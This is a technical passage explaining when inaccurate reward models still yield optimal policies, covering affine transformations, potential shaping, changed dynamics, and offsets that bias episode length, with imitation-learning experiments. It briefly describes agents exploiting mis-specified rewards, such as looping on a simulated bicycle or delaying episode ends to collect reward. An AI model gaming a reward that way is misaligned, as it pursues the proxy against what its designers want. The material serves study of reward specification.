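# When an inaccurate reward model still leads to the best policy: affine errors, shrunken predictions and the errors that matter

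## Reward models, policies and what makes an error harmless

A reward model is a learned or programmed function that predicts how good an outcome is. Designers use one when what they want, such as a helpful answer, is too hard to write as a formula or too expensive to measure every time. A program then picks actions that score well on the predictions, or trains another system to pick them. The reward model stands in for the true reward, R, which is the score the designer really wants to maximise. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, suspect that such stand-ins are the norm. They compare the situation to a doctor who prescribes based on a belief about an illness that nobody can observe directly.

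A reward model's predictions can be very inaccurate and still lead to the best choice. Suppose someone has to choose once among three options whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 5, and a reward model predicts 10.2, 10.4 and 11.0. Every prediction is off by at least 6, but the third option still has the highest prediction, so anyone who follows the model picks the best option. Each prediction is the true reward multiplied by 0.2, plus 10. If R is the true reward, any function aR + b with a greater than zero is a positive affine transformation of R. The multiplier a is the scale (0.2 here) and the constant b is the offset (10 here).

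Another reward model predicts 1, 3.6 and 3.4 for the same options. Its worst error is 1.6, far smaller than any of the errors above, but it leads to the second option, which is worth 2, instead of the third, which is worth 5. So the size of the errors is a poor guide to the harm they do.

### Policies, returns and regret

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding, usually by trial and error, the actions that bring the most reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current situation, here the room's temperature. An action is something the agent (the program in charge) can do, here turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state,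 or the probability of taking each action. Turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise is a policy, though it may not be the best one, because the best policy depends on how fast the room warms and cools.

The thermostat acts many times, so its rewards have to add up to something. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the weight on later rewards falls. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

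The value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then following the policy. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. There can be several, and at least one has no randomness when the agent can see the full state. Regret is the true reward lost by following some policy instead of an optimal one. The regret of a policy π is J(π*) − J(π), where J is the expected true return and π* is an optimal policy. Choosing the second of the three options above has a regret of 5 − 2 = 3.

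That example has only one step, as do many practical problems. Murphy gives the example of online advertising, where the state is the web page, the action is the choice of advert and the reward is a click. Lambert describes the usual training of chatbots in the same way, with the prompt as the state, the whole response as one action, no next state and usually no discounting. In a one-step problem, the value of an action is just its expected reward. In a problem with many steps, a wrong reward in one state can change which action looks best several steps earlier.

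A reward model's prediction error is the predicted reward minus the true one. This differs from the "reward prediction error" of neuroscience and temporal-difference learning (a method that learns values from the gap between successive estimates), which is a learning signal that measures how much better or worse things turned out than the learner expected. Once a learner has fully adapted to a wrong reward model in a predictable environment, the learning signal is zero, but the reward model is as wrong as before.

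### Where reward models come from and how people use them

Many reward models for chatbots come from comparisons. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard recipe: humans or automated judges compare two responses to the same prompt, and training fits a score r to each response so that the scores predict the winners. The formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is

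P(first beats second) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

The probability that one option beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any of the probabilities. The offset of such a reward model is therefore an accident of training and has no meaning. The scale does affect the probabilities, so a model with the wrong scale still picks the right winner but gives the wrong strength of preference. For example, true rewards of 5 and 2 imply that the better option wins about 95% of comparisons, whereas scores of 11.0 and 10.4 for the same options imply about 65%.

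Rewards can also be learned from demonstrations, using inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) stress in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well, and that no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. This ambiguity is harmless if all the candidate rewards lead to the same result in the intended use.

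Designers can also use ordinary regression to fit a model to logged rewards, such as records of which adverts people clicked on. Or they can write a verifier, a program that marks a response right or wrong. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a version in which the reward is 1 if the answer matches a reference and 0 if it doesn't, and a symbolic checker or a suite of unit tests can do the marking. The paper calls such rewards reliable. But Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) write in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that checkers for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer, and that unit tests never cover everything. It seems safer to treat a verifier as another reward model that can make errors.

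Reward models have three main uses. In planning, the environment's response to actions is already known, and a program computes a policy directly from the predicted rewards. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions and training shifts it towards those that score well. For language models, the objective often includes a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. Best-of-N sampling generates N responses to a prompt, scores them and returns the one with the highest score, without training the policy.

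Which of a reward model's errors matter depends on how its scores are used. Lambert works through an example of selecting good responses for further training, with five prompts and four responses to each. One rule keeps the best response to each prompt, and another keeps the five best responses overall. The fifth prompt's best response scores only 0.6, so only the per-prompt rule keeps it. If the reward model scored all four responses to that prompt 0.5 too high, the per-prompt selection would not change, but at least three of the five responses kept by the overall rule would come from that prompt.

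### Three standards of harmlessness

An error might count as harmless if the reward model has the same optimal policies as the true reward, if it ranks all policies in the same order, or if the resulting policy has low regret. The table applies these three different criteria to four reward models for the three options with true rewards 1, 2 and 5.

| Predictions | Mean squared error | Pairs in the right order | Option chosen | Regret | Same ranking of all policies |
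|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2, 10.4, 11.0 | 63.7 | 3 of 3 | third | 0 | yes |
| 1, 4, 5 | 1.3 | 3 of 3 | third | 0 | no |
| 2, 1, 5 | 0.7 | 2 of 3 | third | 0 | no |
| 1, 3.6, 3.4 | 1.7 | 2 of 3 | second | 3 | no |

A reward model with the same optimal policies as the true reward is good enough when the optimiser can be relied on to find one. The two sets of optimal policies have to match exactly, not just overlap. A reward model that predicts 3 for everything makes every policy optimal, including the right one, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

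Real training often stops short of the optimum, so Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and their co-authors suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole order of policies. With the model that predicts 2, 1 and 5, the policy will settle on the first option if training never discovers the third, although the second is better. The model that predicts 1, 4 and 5 ranks the three options correctly but can still misrank policies that choose between them at random. For example, a policy that tosses a coin between the first and third options earns a true reward of 3 on average, while one that always takes the second earns 2, but the model predicts 3 for the coin toss and 4 for the second option. To rank all such policies correctly, a model must also get the gaps between the options in the right proportion.

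Low regret is a less strict standard, since it allows errors that lose little true reward. If the second option were really worth 4.9, a model that ranked it first would fail both of the other standards but lose only 0.1. Low regret is what someone deploying a system cares about, but it is harder to certify because it depends on the true reward and on which policy the optimiser finds. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) therefore look for guarantees on worst-case regret that hold whatever policy the optimisation produces. They also show why the plain distance between two reward functions is not an adequate substitute. Multiplying a reward by a tiny positive number and by its negative gives two functions with almost identical values that rank every pair of policies in opposite orders.

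Researchers usually judge reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons they get right, and this measure has a similar weakness. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that several experiments have found that more accurate reward models do not necessarily produce stronger language models. The table shows one simple reason, since its last two rows have the same accuracy but one loses no true reward and the other loses 3. Shang and colleagues add that the effect of an error depends on the policy at the start of training and on the learning algorithm, and that some errors even speed up progress in true reward. A reward model that is safe in one training run can therefore be harmful in another.

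### The origin in utility theory

The idea that a measure of goodness has no natural zero or unit predates reinforcement learning. In the 1940s, von Neumann and Morgenstern derived a numerical utility from choices between gambles in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The textbook *Game Theory* (2013) gives the result in its modern form: if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, a utility function represents them, and that function is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

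If the three options have rewards of 1, 2 and 5, a person who maximises expected reward is indifferent between the second option for certain and a gamble with a one-quarter chance of the third and a three-quarters chance of the first, because ¼ × 5 + ¾ × 1 = 2. Predictions of 10.2, 10.4 and 11.0 give the same break-even chance of one-quarter, because ¼ × 11.0 + ¾ × 10.2 = 10.4. Predictions of 1, 4 and 5 would raise it to three-quarters. We can infer this break-even chance from a person's choices between gambles, but not the zero point or scale of the rewards.

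In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, Skalse and colleagues apply the result to reinforcement learning by treating a whole run as the outcome and its return as the utility. The freedom to rescale and shift therefore applies to the return. Whether it also applies to the reward at each step depends on the task.

The theorem also has assumptions that real people may not meet. Lambert notes that measured preferences may not be transitive (someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A) and that they drift over time. The mathematics of harmless errors assumes a fixed true reward. When preferences are intransitive or drift, no single true reward exists for a reward model to be an affine copy of, and it is less clear what counts as an error.

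Someone judging a reward model then has to answer these questions. Their order matters somewhat, because measuring how close a model is to an affine copy is of little use if the task makes affine copies unsafe.

1. Is the error a change of scale and offset, or some other change that provably leaves the best policy alone?
2. Can the agent influence how long the task lasts, so that a constant added at every step favours long runs or short ones?
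3. Does the training algorithm react to the scale and offset even where the best policy does not depend on them?
4. How much error remains after removing the best-fitting scale and offset?
5. If the remaining error is random, how likely is it that the highest score belongs to a lucky mistake?
6. What happens on inputs unlike the training data, where predictions may shrink towards a constant?
7. Do the errors favour particular states or kinds of response that training could steer the policy towards?
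8. Given the answers, is the likely regret small enough to go ahead?

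## Which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged

Multiplying the reward by a positive constant and adding a constant to it leaves the best policy unchanged in any task where the agent cannot affect the number of steps. A few lines of algebra prove this and show where the result stops applying.

### Scaling and shifting every reward

Take a continuing task, which never ends, with a discount factor γ below 1. Suppose the agent takes some action, then follows some policy, and earns true rewards of r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, with a return of G. A reward model that predicts aR + b gives the same run a return of

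G′ = (ar₀ + b) + γ(ar₁ + b) + γ²(ar₂ + b) + …

Collecting the terms in a and b separately gives

G′ = a(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) + b(1 + γ + γ² + …) = aG + b/(1 − γ).

This holds for every possible run, so it also holds on average. If Q is the true value of the action, its value under the model is

Q′ = aQ + b/(1 − γ).

The offset b/(1 − γ) is the same for every action in every state, and multiplying values by a positive number doesn't change their order, so the best action stays best. For example, with a = 0.2, b = 10 and γ = 0.9, two actions with true values of 30 and 20 get values of 106 and 104. Both values are far too high and the gap has shrunk from 10 to 2, but the first action still has the higher value.

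By the same algebra, a policy's expected return J becomes aJ + b/(1 − γ). The model therefore ranks every pair of policies correctly, including policies that choose actions at random.

In a task with a fixed number of steps, the sum of discount factors has finitely many terms. With k steps left, adding a constant b to every reward shifts the value of every action by b(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), or by bk without discounting. The shift gets smaller as the run goes on, but at each step it is the same for all actions, so the best policy does not change. This argument requires that the agent cannot influence k, so it does not apply when the agent can end a run early.

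Engineers rely on this result when they rescale rewards. In *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023) trained simulated robot arms on learned rewards, which they scaled to between −1 and 1 for reaching a pose and between −3 and 3 for placing a cube. They justify the scaling on the grounds that affine transformations do not alter the optimal policy. They normalise rewards because reinforcement learning is sensitive to reward scale in practice, which the proof does not cover.

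The scale a must be positive. If a = 0, every action has the value b/(1 − γ), so every policy is optimal under the model. If a is negative, the order reverses, and a policy that maximises the model's return minimises the true one. For the three options worth 1, 2 and 5, a scale of −0.1 and an offset of 3 give predictions of 2.9, 2.8 and 2.5. The mean squared error is only 3.5, but the option with the highest prediction is the worst one, worth 4 less than the best.

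### Why the right order of rewards is not enough

A reward model whose prediction rises whenever the true reward rises can still lead to the wrong policy when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 4 for certain or an even chance of 9 or 0. The gamble is the better choice because its average reward is 4.5. A reward model that predicts the square root of the true reward puts 9, 4 and 0 in the right order, but its prediction is 2 for the certain option and averages 1.5 for the gamble. An agent that maximizes the average predicted reward therefore takes the certain 4.

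The rule also fails when nothing is random, if rewards add up over several steps. Suppose one route yields three rewards of 1 and another yields a single reward of 10. Clipping every reward at 1 makes the first route worth 3 and the second worth 1 (ignoring discounting). The ties that clipping creates aren't the cause, because the first route would still score higher if the model added back a hundredth of whatever exceeds 1. The reward of 10 would then become 1.09, and all rewards would be in strictly the right order.

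Averages and sums depend on the gaps between rewards, and an increasing function can stretch some gaps and squeeze others. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an argument that shows why only a straight line will do. Let L be the lowest possible return, H the highest and G any return in between. For some probability p,

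G = (1 − p)L + pH,

so getting G for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that yields H with probability p and L otherwise. A transformation f that preserves all preferences between gambles has to preserve this tie as well:

f(G) = (1 − p)f(L) + pf(H).

So f(G) lies the same fraction of the way from f(L) to f(H) as G lies from L to H. Since this is true for every G, f is a straight line, and its slope is positive because f(H) must still be greater than f(L). In the square-root example, the true reward of 4 lies 4/9 of the way from 0 to 9, so a gamble on 9 is worth taking if its chance of success is above 4/9. The square root of 4 lies 2/3 of the way from 0 to 3, so under the model the gamble is worth taking only if the chance is above 2/3. The even chance falls between the two thresholds, so the model leads to the wrong choice.

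The order of the rewards is enough to identify the best option in a one-step choice where each option's outcome is certain. No rewards have to be averaged or added, so the best option is the one with the largest reward, and any strictly increasing transformation keeps that reward largest. Best-of-N sampling is close to this case. If a chatbot's reward model always scores better responses to a prompt higher, the sampler returns the same response whatever the gaps between the scores. The order is not enough, however, to compare policies that choose at random, as the earlier coin toss showed.

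The need for correct gaps affects which data are good enough to train a reward model on. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, Skalse and colleagues compare judges who always prefer the run with the higher return with judges who sometimes make mistakes, more often when the two returns are close. Perfect judges reveal only the order of the runs, which isn't enough when the environment is random. Imperfect judges also reveal the gaps between returns, through how often they get each comparison wrong. This requires many judgements of each pair, and mistakes that follow the assumed formula.

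### Potential shaping

A harmless error need not be the same size everywhere. This became clear from reward shaping, in which designers add extra rewards to guide a learner towards its goal. Careless additions can ruin the policy. In one well-known case, a learner given extra reward for progress towards a goal on a simulated bicycle learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward forever. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced such failures to the form of the added reward and found a form that never changes which policy is best.

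Their method gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each step from s to the next state s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The potentials can be any numbers at all. Over a run that starts in state s₀, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) cancels with −γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) cancels with −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. After n steps, only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains, and the first term shrinks to zero as n grows. The added rewards therefore total −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. The value of each action in a state s changes from Q to Q − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, so the best action stays the same.

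Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain what went wrong with the bicycle. Without discounting, an addition to the reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if it sums to zero around every loop. If the potential were minus the distance to the goal, the penalty for riding away from the goal would exactly cancel the reward for riding back.

A constant offset turns out to be potential shaping with the same potential in every state. Setting Φ = −b/(1 − γ) everywhere adds

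γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ = b

to every reward. With b = 10 and γ = 0.9, the potential is −100 in every state, and subtracting it raises every value by 100, as the earlier formula requires. Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026), in *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, use such a constant potential to subtract the largest reward from all the others, so that no reward is above zero. In tasks that can end, the potential of a final state has to be zero, so a constant potential is no longer allowed there unless it is zero too.

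Baroncini and colleagues also describe what happens if the potential of each state is its true value under the best policy. Shaping then turns the reward for each action, averaged over the next state, into the action's advantage, which is its long-run value minus the value of the state. The best actions all get 0 and the others get negative numbers. In their smallest example, which has one state and two actions, rewards of 1 and 2 become −1 and 0. A reward model with this error could be wrong about almost every reward in a large task, but the agent could still act optimally by taking the action with the highest predicted immediate reward, without looking ahead.

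Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change other than potential shaping and positive scaling can lead to a suboptimal policy unless one makes further assumptions about the task. This condition matters because someone judging a reward model often knows something about the task.

### All the changes that keep policies in order

If the environment's dynamics (the probability of each next state after each action) are known, another sort of error becomes harmless. A reward can depend on the state the agent lands in as well as on its action. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability and earns a true reward of 3 either way. A reward model that predicts 6 for one state and 0 for the other is wrong every time, but its predictions still average 3, and expected returns depend only on that average. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, Skalse and colleagues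 call this kind of change S′-redistribution, or redistribution over next states. It also covers any error in the reward for a transition that can never happen.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for given dynamics and a given discount factor, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution over next states turns one into the other. Their proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the task continues forever, and that every state is reachable.

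These changes preserve the ranking of policies because redistribution leaves each policy's expected return J unchanged, scaling multiplies it by a positive number, and shaping subtracts the average potential of the starting state, which is the same for all policies. It is harder to prove that no other change preserves the ranking. The proof uses the fact that J is a sum of the rewards for each transition, each weighted by the expected discounted number of times the policy makes that transition. Two such sums can rank all policies the same way only if, over the weights that policies can produce, one sum is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

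The theorem also shows that only a small part of a reward matters. In a task with 10 states and 4 actions, a reward that depends on the state, the action and the next state consists of 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 numbers. Removing redistribution and shaping leaves only 10 × (4 − 1) = 30 dimensions, and removing the scale leaves 29. In the one-step choice between options worth 1, 2 and 5, the same count leaves a single number, the break-even chance of one-quarter found earlier. Skalse and colleagues base their *STARC* distance between rewards on this theorem, removing the harmless differences before comparing what remains.

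Someone who cares only about the best policies, and not about the order of the rest, can tolerate far more. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* describes the full class of such changes, which its authors call optimality-preserving transformations. A new reward R₂ belongs to the class if one can assign each state a number ψ(s) such that

expected value of [R₂ + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

for every action in every state, with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under the true reward. The numbers ψ(s) are the values of the states under R₂. The inequality means that no action is worth more than the value of its state, and the equality condition means that the right actions, and only those, reach it.

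The definition allows any choice of state values, as long as each optimal action's reward makes the action's value equal to its state's value and every other action's reward leaves that action's value lower. In the one-step choice, the third option could get a prediction of 7 and the other two any numbers below 7, such as −40 and 6.9.

This class of errors is hard to use as a test of a reward model, because checking whether an error belongs to it requires knowing which actions are optimal. Someone who already knew that would have little need for the model. A change of scale or a potential difference is more useful because it leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the true reward is.

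### Offsets that differ between states

Reward models often score responses too high in some situations and too low in others. Suppose a chatbot's reward model scores every response to a medical question 2 points too low. The best response to each medical question still gets the highest score, and every policy's expected score falls by the same amount, 2 times the share of medical questions. This offset doesn't change the best policy because the chatbot can't make users ask about something else. Over many steps, an offset that depends only on the state is also harmless if the agent's actions don't affect which states come next, as when the state is the weather.

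Multiplying rewards by a positive scale that differs between prompts keeps the best response to each prompt the same, but it can change how policies rank. Suppose a good response is worth 1 more than a bad one on prompt X and 2 more on prompt Y, and both prompts are equally common. A policy that does well only on Y is better than one that does well only on X. If the reward model multiplies only the rewards on X by 5, the policy that does well only on X gets the higher average reward.

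When the agent can choose its state, an offset attached to a state acts as an extra reward for being there. For example, suppose an environment has two states, A and B, and the agent can stay or move at each step, with γ = 0.9. The reward is 1 for staying in A, 2 for staying in B and 0 for moving. The table compares the true reward with two models. One adds 3 to the reward for every action in A, and the other has an error that is potential shaping, with potentials of −30 for A and 0 for B.

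| | True reward | 3 added in A | Potential shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 3 | 30 |
| Stay in B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | 0 | −27 |
| From A: stay there for good | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| From A: move to B for good | 18 | 21 | 48 |
| From B: stay there for good | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| From B: move to A for good | 9 | 36 | 9 |

The best policy under the true reward is to go to B and stay there. Adding 3 to the reward in A makes the best policy to go to A and stay there, which lowers the true return by 8 if the agent starts in A and by 11 if it starts in B. The shaped model also overestimates the reward for staying in A by 3, and its errors about moving are much larger, but it still leads to the best policy. It adds 30 to the reward for leaving A and subtracts 27 from the reward for entering it, so the agent gains no advantage by staying in A.

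An offset that depends only on the current state is rarely a potential difference. To be one, it would have to equal γ times the expected potential of the next state, minus the potential of the current state, for every action. In this example, staying in A and moving to B would have to add the same amount to the reward, so A and B would need equal potentials, which would make the offset the same in both states. Also allowing the reward to be rescaled doesn't help here. By Skalse and Abate's theorem, any difference between the offsets of A and B therefore puts some policies in the wrong order.

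The best policy can stay the same even when an error changes the full order of policies. If the model adds c to every reward in A, staying there for good looks worth 10 + 10c and moving to B for good looks worth 18 + c. The agent stays in A only if c exceeds 8/9, so an offset of 0.5 would leave the best policy unchanged. But the limit of 8/9 depends on the true rewards, which someone judging the model usually doesn't know.

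### Changing the dynamics or the discount factor

Designers often train a reward model in one environment and use it in another, for example when they move a robot from a simulator to the real world. The table shows which harmless errors remain harmless in a continuing task.

| Change to the reward | Keeps the order of all policies | Safe under new dynamics | Safe with a new discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
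| Positive scale and constant offset | yes | yes | yes |
| Potential shaping | yes | yes | not in general |
| Redistribution over next states | yes | not in general | yes |
| Other optimality-preserving changes | no, only the best policies | not in general | not in general |

Redistribution causes the most trouble. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid on which the agent moves up, down, left or right. During training the floor is slippery, so an agent that tries to go right lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each with probability one-third. Suppose the true reward is 1 for any of these landings, −1 for the corresponding landings to the left, and 0 for straight up or down, but a reward model predicts −1 for landing directly to the right, 2 for each of the two diagonal landings, and the opposite numbers on the left. Trying to go right still gets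 an average reward of (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, and the model gives the right average for every other action too. If the floor stops being slippery, an agent that tries to go right always lands directly to the right, where the model predicts −1, so an agent that follows the model goes left when it should go right.

The dynamics do not have to change much. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities differ at all, a reward that is perfectly harmless under the old dynamics can have any expected value whatsoever under the new ones. The proof comes down to two equations for each action. Suppose an action leads to two possible states with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 in training and 0.6 and 0.4 in deployment, and its true reward is always 1. For the model to be right on average in training but predict −100 on average in deployment, its predictions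 x and y for the two states must satisfy

0.5x + 0.5y = 1 and 0.6x + 0.4y = −100.

The solution is x = −504 and y = 506. The equations have a solution whenever the two sets of probabilities differ, so any other number could replace −100.

In the same example, a small change in the dynamics caused a large error only because the model's predictions were around 500. If they had to lie between −10 and 10, moving a tenth of the probability from one state to the other could change the expected reward by at most 2. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible reward model, but if a model's outputs are bounded, a small change in the dynamics can cause only a limited error at each step.

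A more ordinary version of the problem arises when the reward model's input leaves out the next state. Suppose a robot crossing an icy path earns 1 if it stays upright and −10 if it falls, and that it falls 10% of the time in the simulator. A model given only the state and the action learns the average reward, −0.1. If the real robot falls half the time, the true average is −4.5, but the model still predicts −0.1. Leaving out the next state prevents the cancellations in the slippery grid, but it builds the simulator's probabilities into the predictions. Neither problem arises when the reward does not depend on the next state, as in the usual one-step treatment of chatbots.

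Potential shaping has the opposite weakness, since it leaves the best policy unchanged whatever the dynamics but depends on the discount factor. Skalse and Abate give an example in which the agent can go from a starting state to a final one either directly or through a middle state. The model overstates the reward for entering the middle state by γX and understates the reward for leaving it by X. The second reward comes one step later and is discounted by γ, so the two errors cancel. If the model is used with a different discount factor, its value for the route through the middle state is off by X times the difference between the two factors. With X = 1,000, going from 0.9 to 0.95 makes that route look 50 worse than it is.

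Demonstrations from a single environment cannot reveal these hidden errors. Skalse and Abate show that redistributing the reward does not change an expert's behaviour under the standard models of how that behaviour depends on reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* suggests that data from several environments can narrow the set of possible rewards. In the example with two possible next states, a model that must give the right average reward under both sets of probabilities has to predict 1 for each state, which is the true reward.

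## Tasks whose length the agent can choose

A constant offset can do harm when the agent affects how long an episode lasts (an episode is one run of a task from start to finish). The agent collects the offset at every step, so long episodes gain more from it than short ones. If an episode lasts T steps and there is no discounting, a model that predicts aR + b gives it a return of

G′ = aG + bT.

A policy's expected return becomes aJ plus b times the expected length of its episodes, so the offset b favours longer episodes if it is positive and shorter ones if it is negative.

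Suppose one route to a goal takes 3 steps and another takes 8, and the true reward is −1 per step, so the true returns are −3 and −8. A model that adds 2 to every reward predicts +1 per step. The predicted returns are then +3 and +8, and the agent takes the longer route. If it can walk in circles, it never reaches the goal, because every extra step adds predicted reward.

The worse of two routes looks better once b times the difference in length exceeds a times the difference in true return. Here both differences are 5, so the order flips when b exceeds a. If the model also shrinks the rewards, a smaller offset can flip the order. With a = 0.2, an offset of 0.3 is enough. Discounting weakens the effect but doesn't remove it, because the offset still adds b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the predicted return, and this grows with T. With γ = 0.9 and b = 2, it adds 5.4 for the short route and 11.4 for the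 long one.

The invariance proof fails here because the model's rewards are not aR + b at every step. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, describe a finished episode as one that has entered an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every step has a reward of zero. The offset b changes the rewards before the end but not these zeros, so it changes the reward for continuing relative to the reward for having finished.

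Designers sometimes use this effect deliberately. *HuMBLE* (2026), which trains robots to walk, adds a constant positive reward at each time step to discourage episodes from ending early. The effect can also be accidental. The practical guide *Deep Dive into Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Biological and Robotic Systems* (2024) warns that an agent may stay just outside an area that would end the episode and collect small rewards there, or find an easy way to end the episode to avoid more negative rewards.

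### Why equal-length comparisons cannot fix the offset

For robots and games, people often compare short clips of behaviour, and training fits a reward for each step so that the clips' total rewards predict which clip people prefer. If both clips have n steps, adding a constant c to every reward adds cn to both totals and leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

Even infinitely many such comparisons therefore can't determine the offset, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In their example, each step towards a goal on a grid has a reward of −1. Changing that reward to +1 leaves every preference probability the same but makes the best policy avoid the goal. In their grid worlds with variable episode lengths, the standard method performed catastrophically without a correction, with both human and synthetic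 preferences. They suggest that this may partly explain why researchers so often make every episode the same length.

They also propose assuming instead that people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions are closer to optimal. Under that assumption the comparisons do determine the set of best policies, since a shift that changed which actions are best would change the preferences too. But it requires judges who can recognise a good decision.

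A chatbot's reward model avoids the problem if it gives one score to a whole response, because each response's score then includes the offset exactly once. The problem returns if the model scores each step and training adds up the scores.

### Experiments with imitation and preference learning

The cleanest test is a pair of small tasks in *DERAIL*, a suite of diagnostic environments (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020). The agent can alternate between two states for up to 10 steps, or move from the second state to a third that ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+ every reward is +1, so the best policy keeps alternating for all 10 steps. In EarlyTerm− every reward is −1, so the best policy ends the episode as soon as it can. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards long or short episodes will do well on one task and badly on the other.

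The researchers ran each algorithm with 15 random seeds and 500,000 time steps per run. Three of the algorithms were implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a classifier called a discriminator to tell an expert's actions from the learner's, then rewards the learner for actions that pass as the expert's. Two implementations matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third matched the expert on EarlyTerm− and did worse than random on EarlyTerm+. Testing on only one task could therefore have made a biased implementation appear to work perfectly.

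The suite also included an algorithm that learns from preferences between equal-length clips. Its performance ranged from random to expert across seeds. All clips in these tasks have the same total reward, so the algorithm learned nothing from comparing them and kept whatever offset its random initialisation had given it. This failure follows from Knox and colleagues' argument.

In GAIL the bias comes from the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. If D is the estimated probability that an action came from the expert, −log(1 − D) is never negative and log D is never positive. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) shows that the nonnegative reward can fail even with a perfect discriminator, where the reward is R for the expert's action and 0 for any other. One step before the goal, finishing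 gives R and then nothing. Repeatedly stepping aside and back gives 0, R, 0, R and so on, for a discounted return of γR/(1 − γ²). Looping has the higher return whenever γ is above about 0.62, and at γ = 0.99 its return is almost 50 times that of finishing.

They then trained agents on five small grid worlds, using 1,000 expert episodes. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal. In the other three, a mistake such as opening the wrong door or touching lava can also end it. The table gives the share of test episodes in which the agent completed the task. The constant rewards come from fixing D at 0.5, so those agents learned nothing from the expert.

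| Reward per step | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive, learned | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always positive, constant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative, learned | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Always negative, constant | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Either sign, learned | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

With learned positive rewards, episodes ran to the time limit in all five worlds. A constant negative reward solved Empty perfectly without any information about the task, because the only way to stop losing points was to reach the goal. In GoToDoor, where opening any of four doors ends the episode and only the red one counts, it sent the agent to the nearest door. (The paper's text puts the success rate there at 25%, which is what chance would give, rather than 38%.)

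The last row uses log D − log(1 − D), which can take either sign. It is less certain that this reward beats the learned negative one than that the positive one fails. Each figure comes from 3 seeds and 60 test episodes, so a gap such as 91% against 83% could easily be luck. Allowing both signs also doesn't guarantee the right offset. Kostrikov and colleagues note that the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner from the expert early in training, so this reward starts out mostly negative and agents often learn to end episodes early.

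Kostrikov and colleagues had already found that a favourable bias can be misleading. An untrained discriminator that always output 0.5 led to about a third of the expert's score on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls into a bad pose. This beat behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrations directly. The same positive reward formula failed completely on a robot-arm task that required finishing quickly, even with 600 human demonstrations.

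### Language models that decide when to stop

These experiments used small simulated tasks, but more recent work has found similar failures in language models. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that the environment usually ends an episode in classic reinforcement learning, whereas a language model ends its own by emitting an end-of-sequence token. The policy therefore always controls the length.

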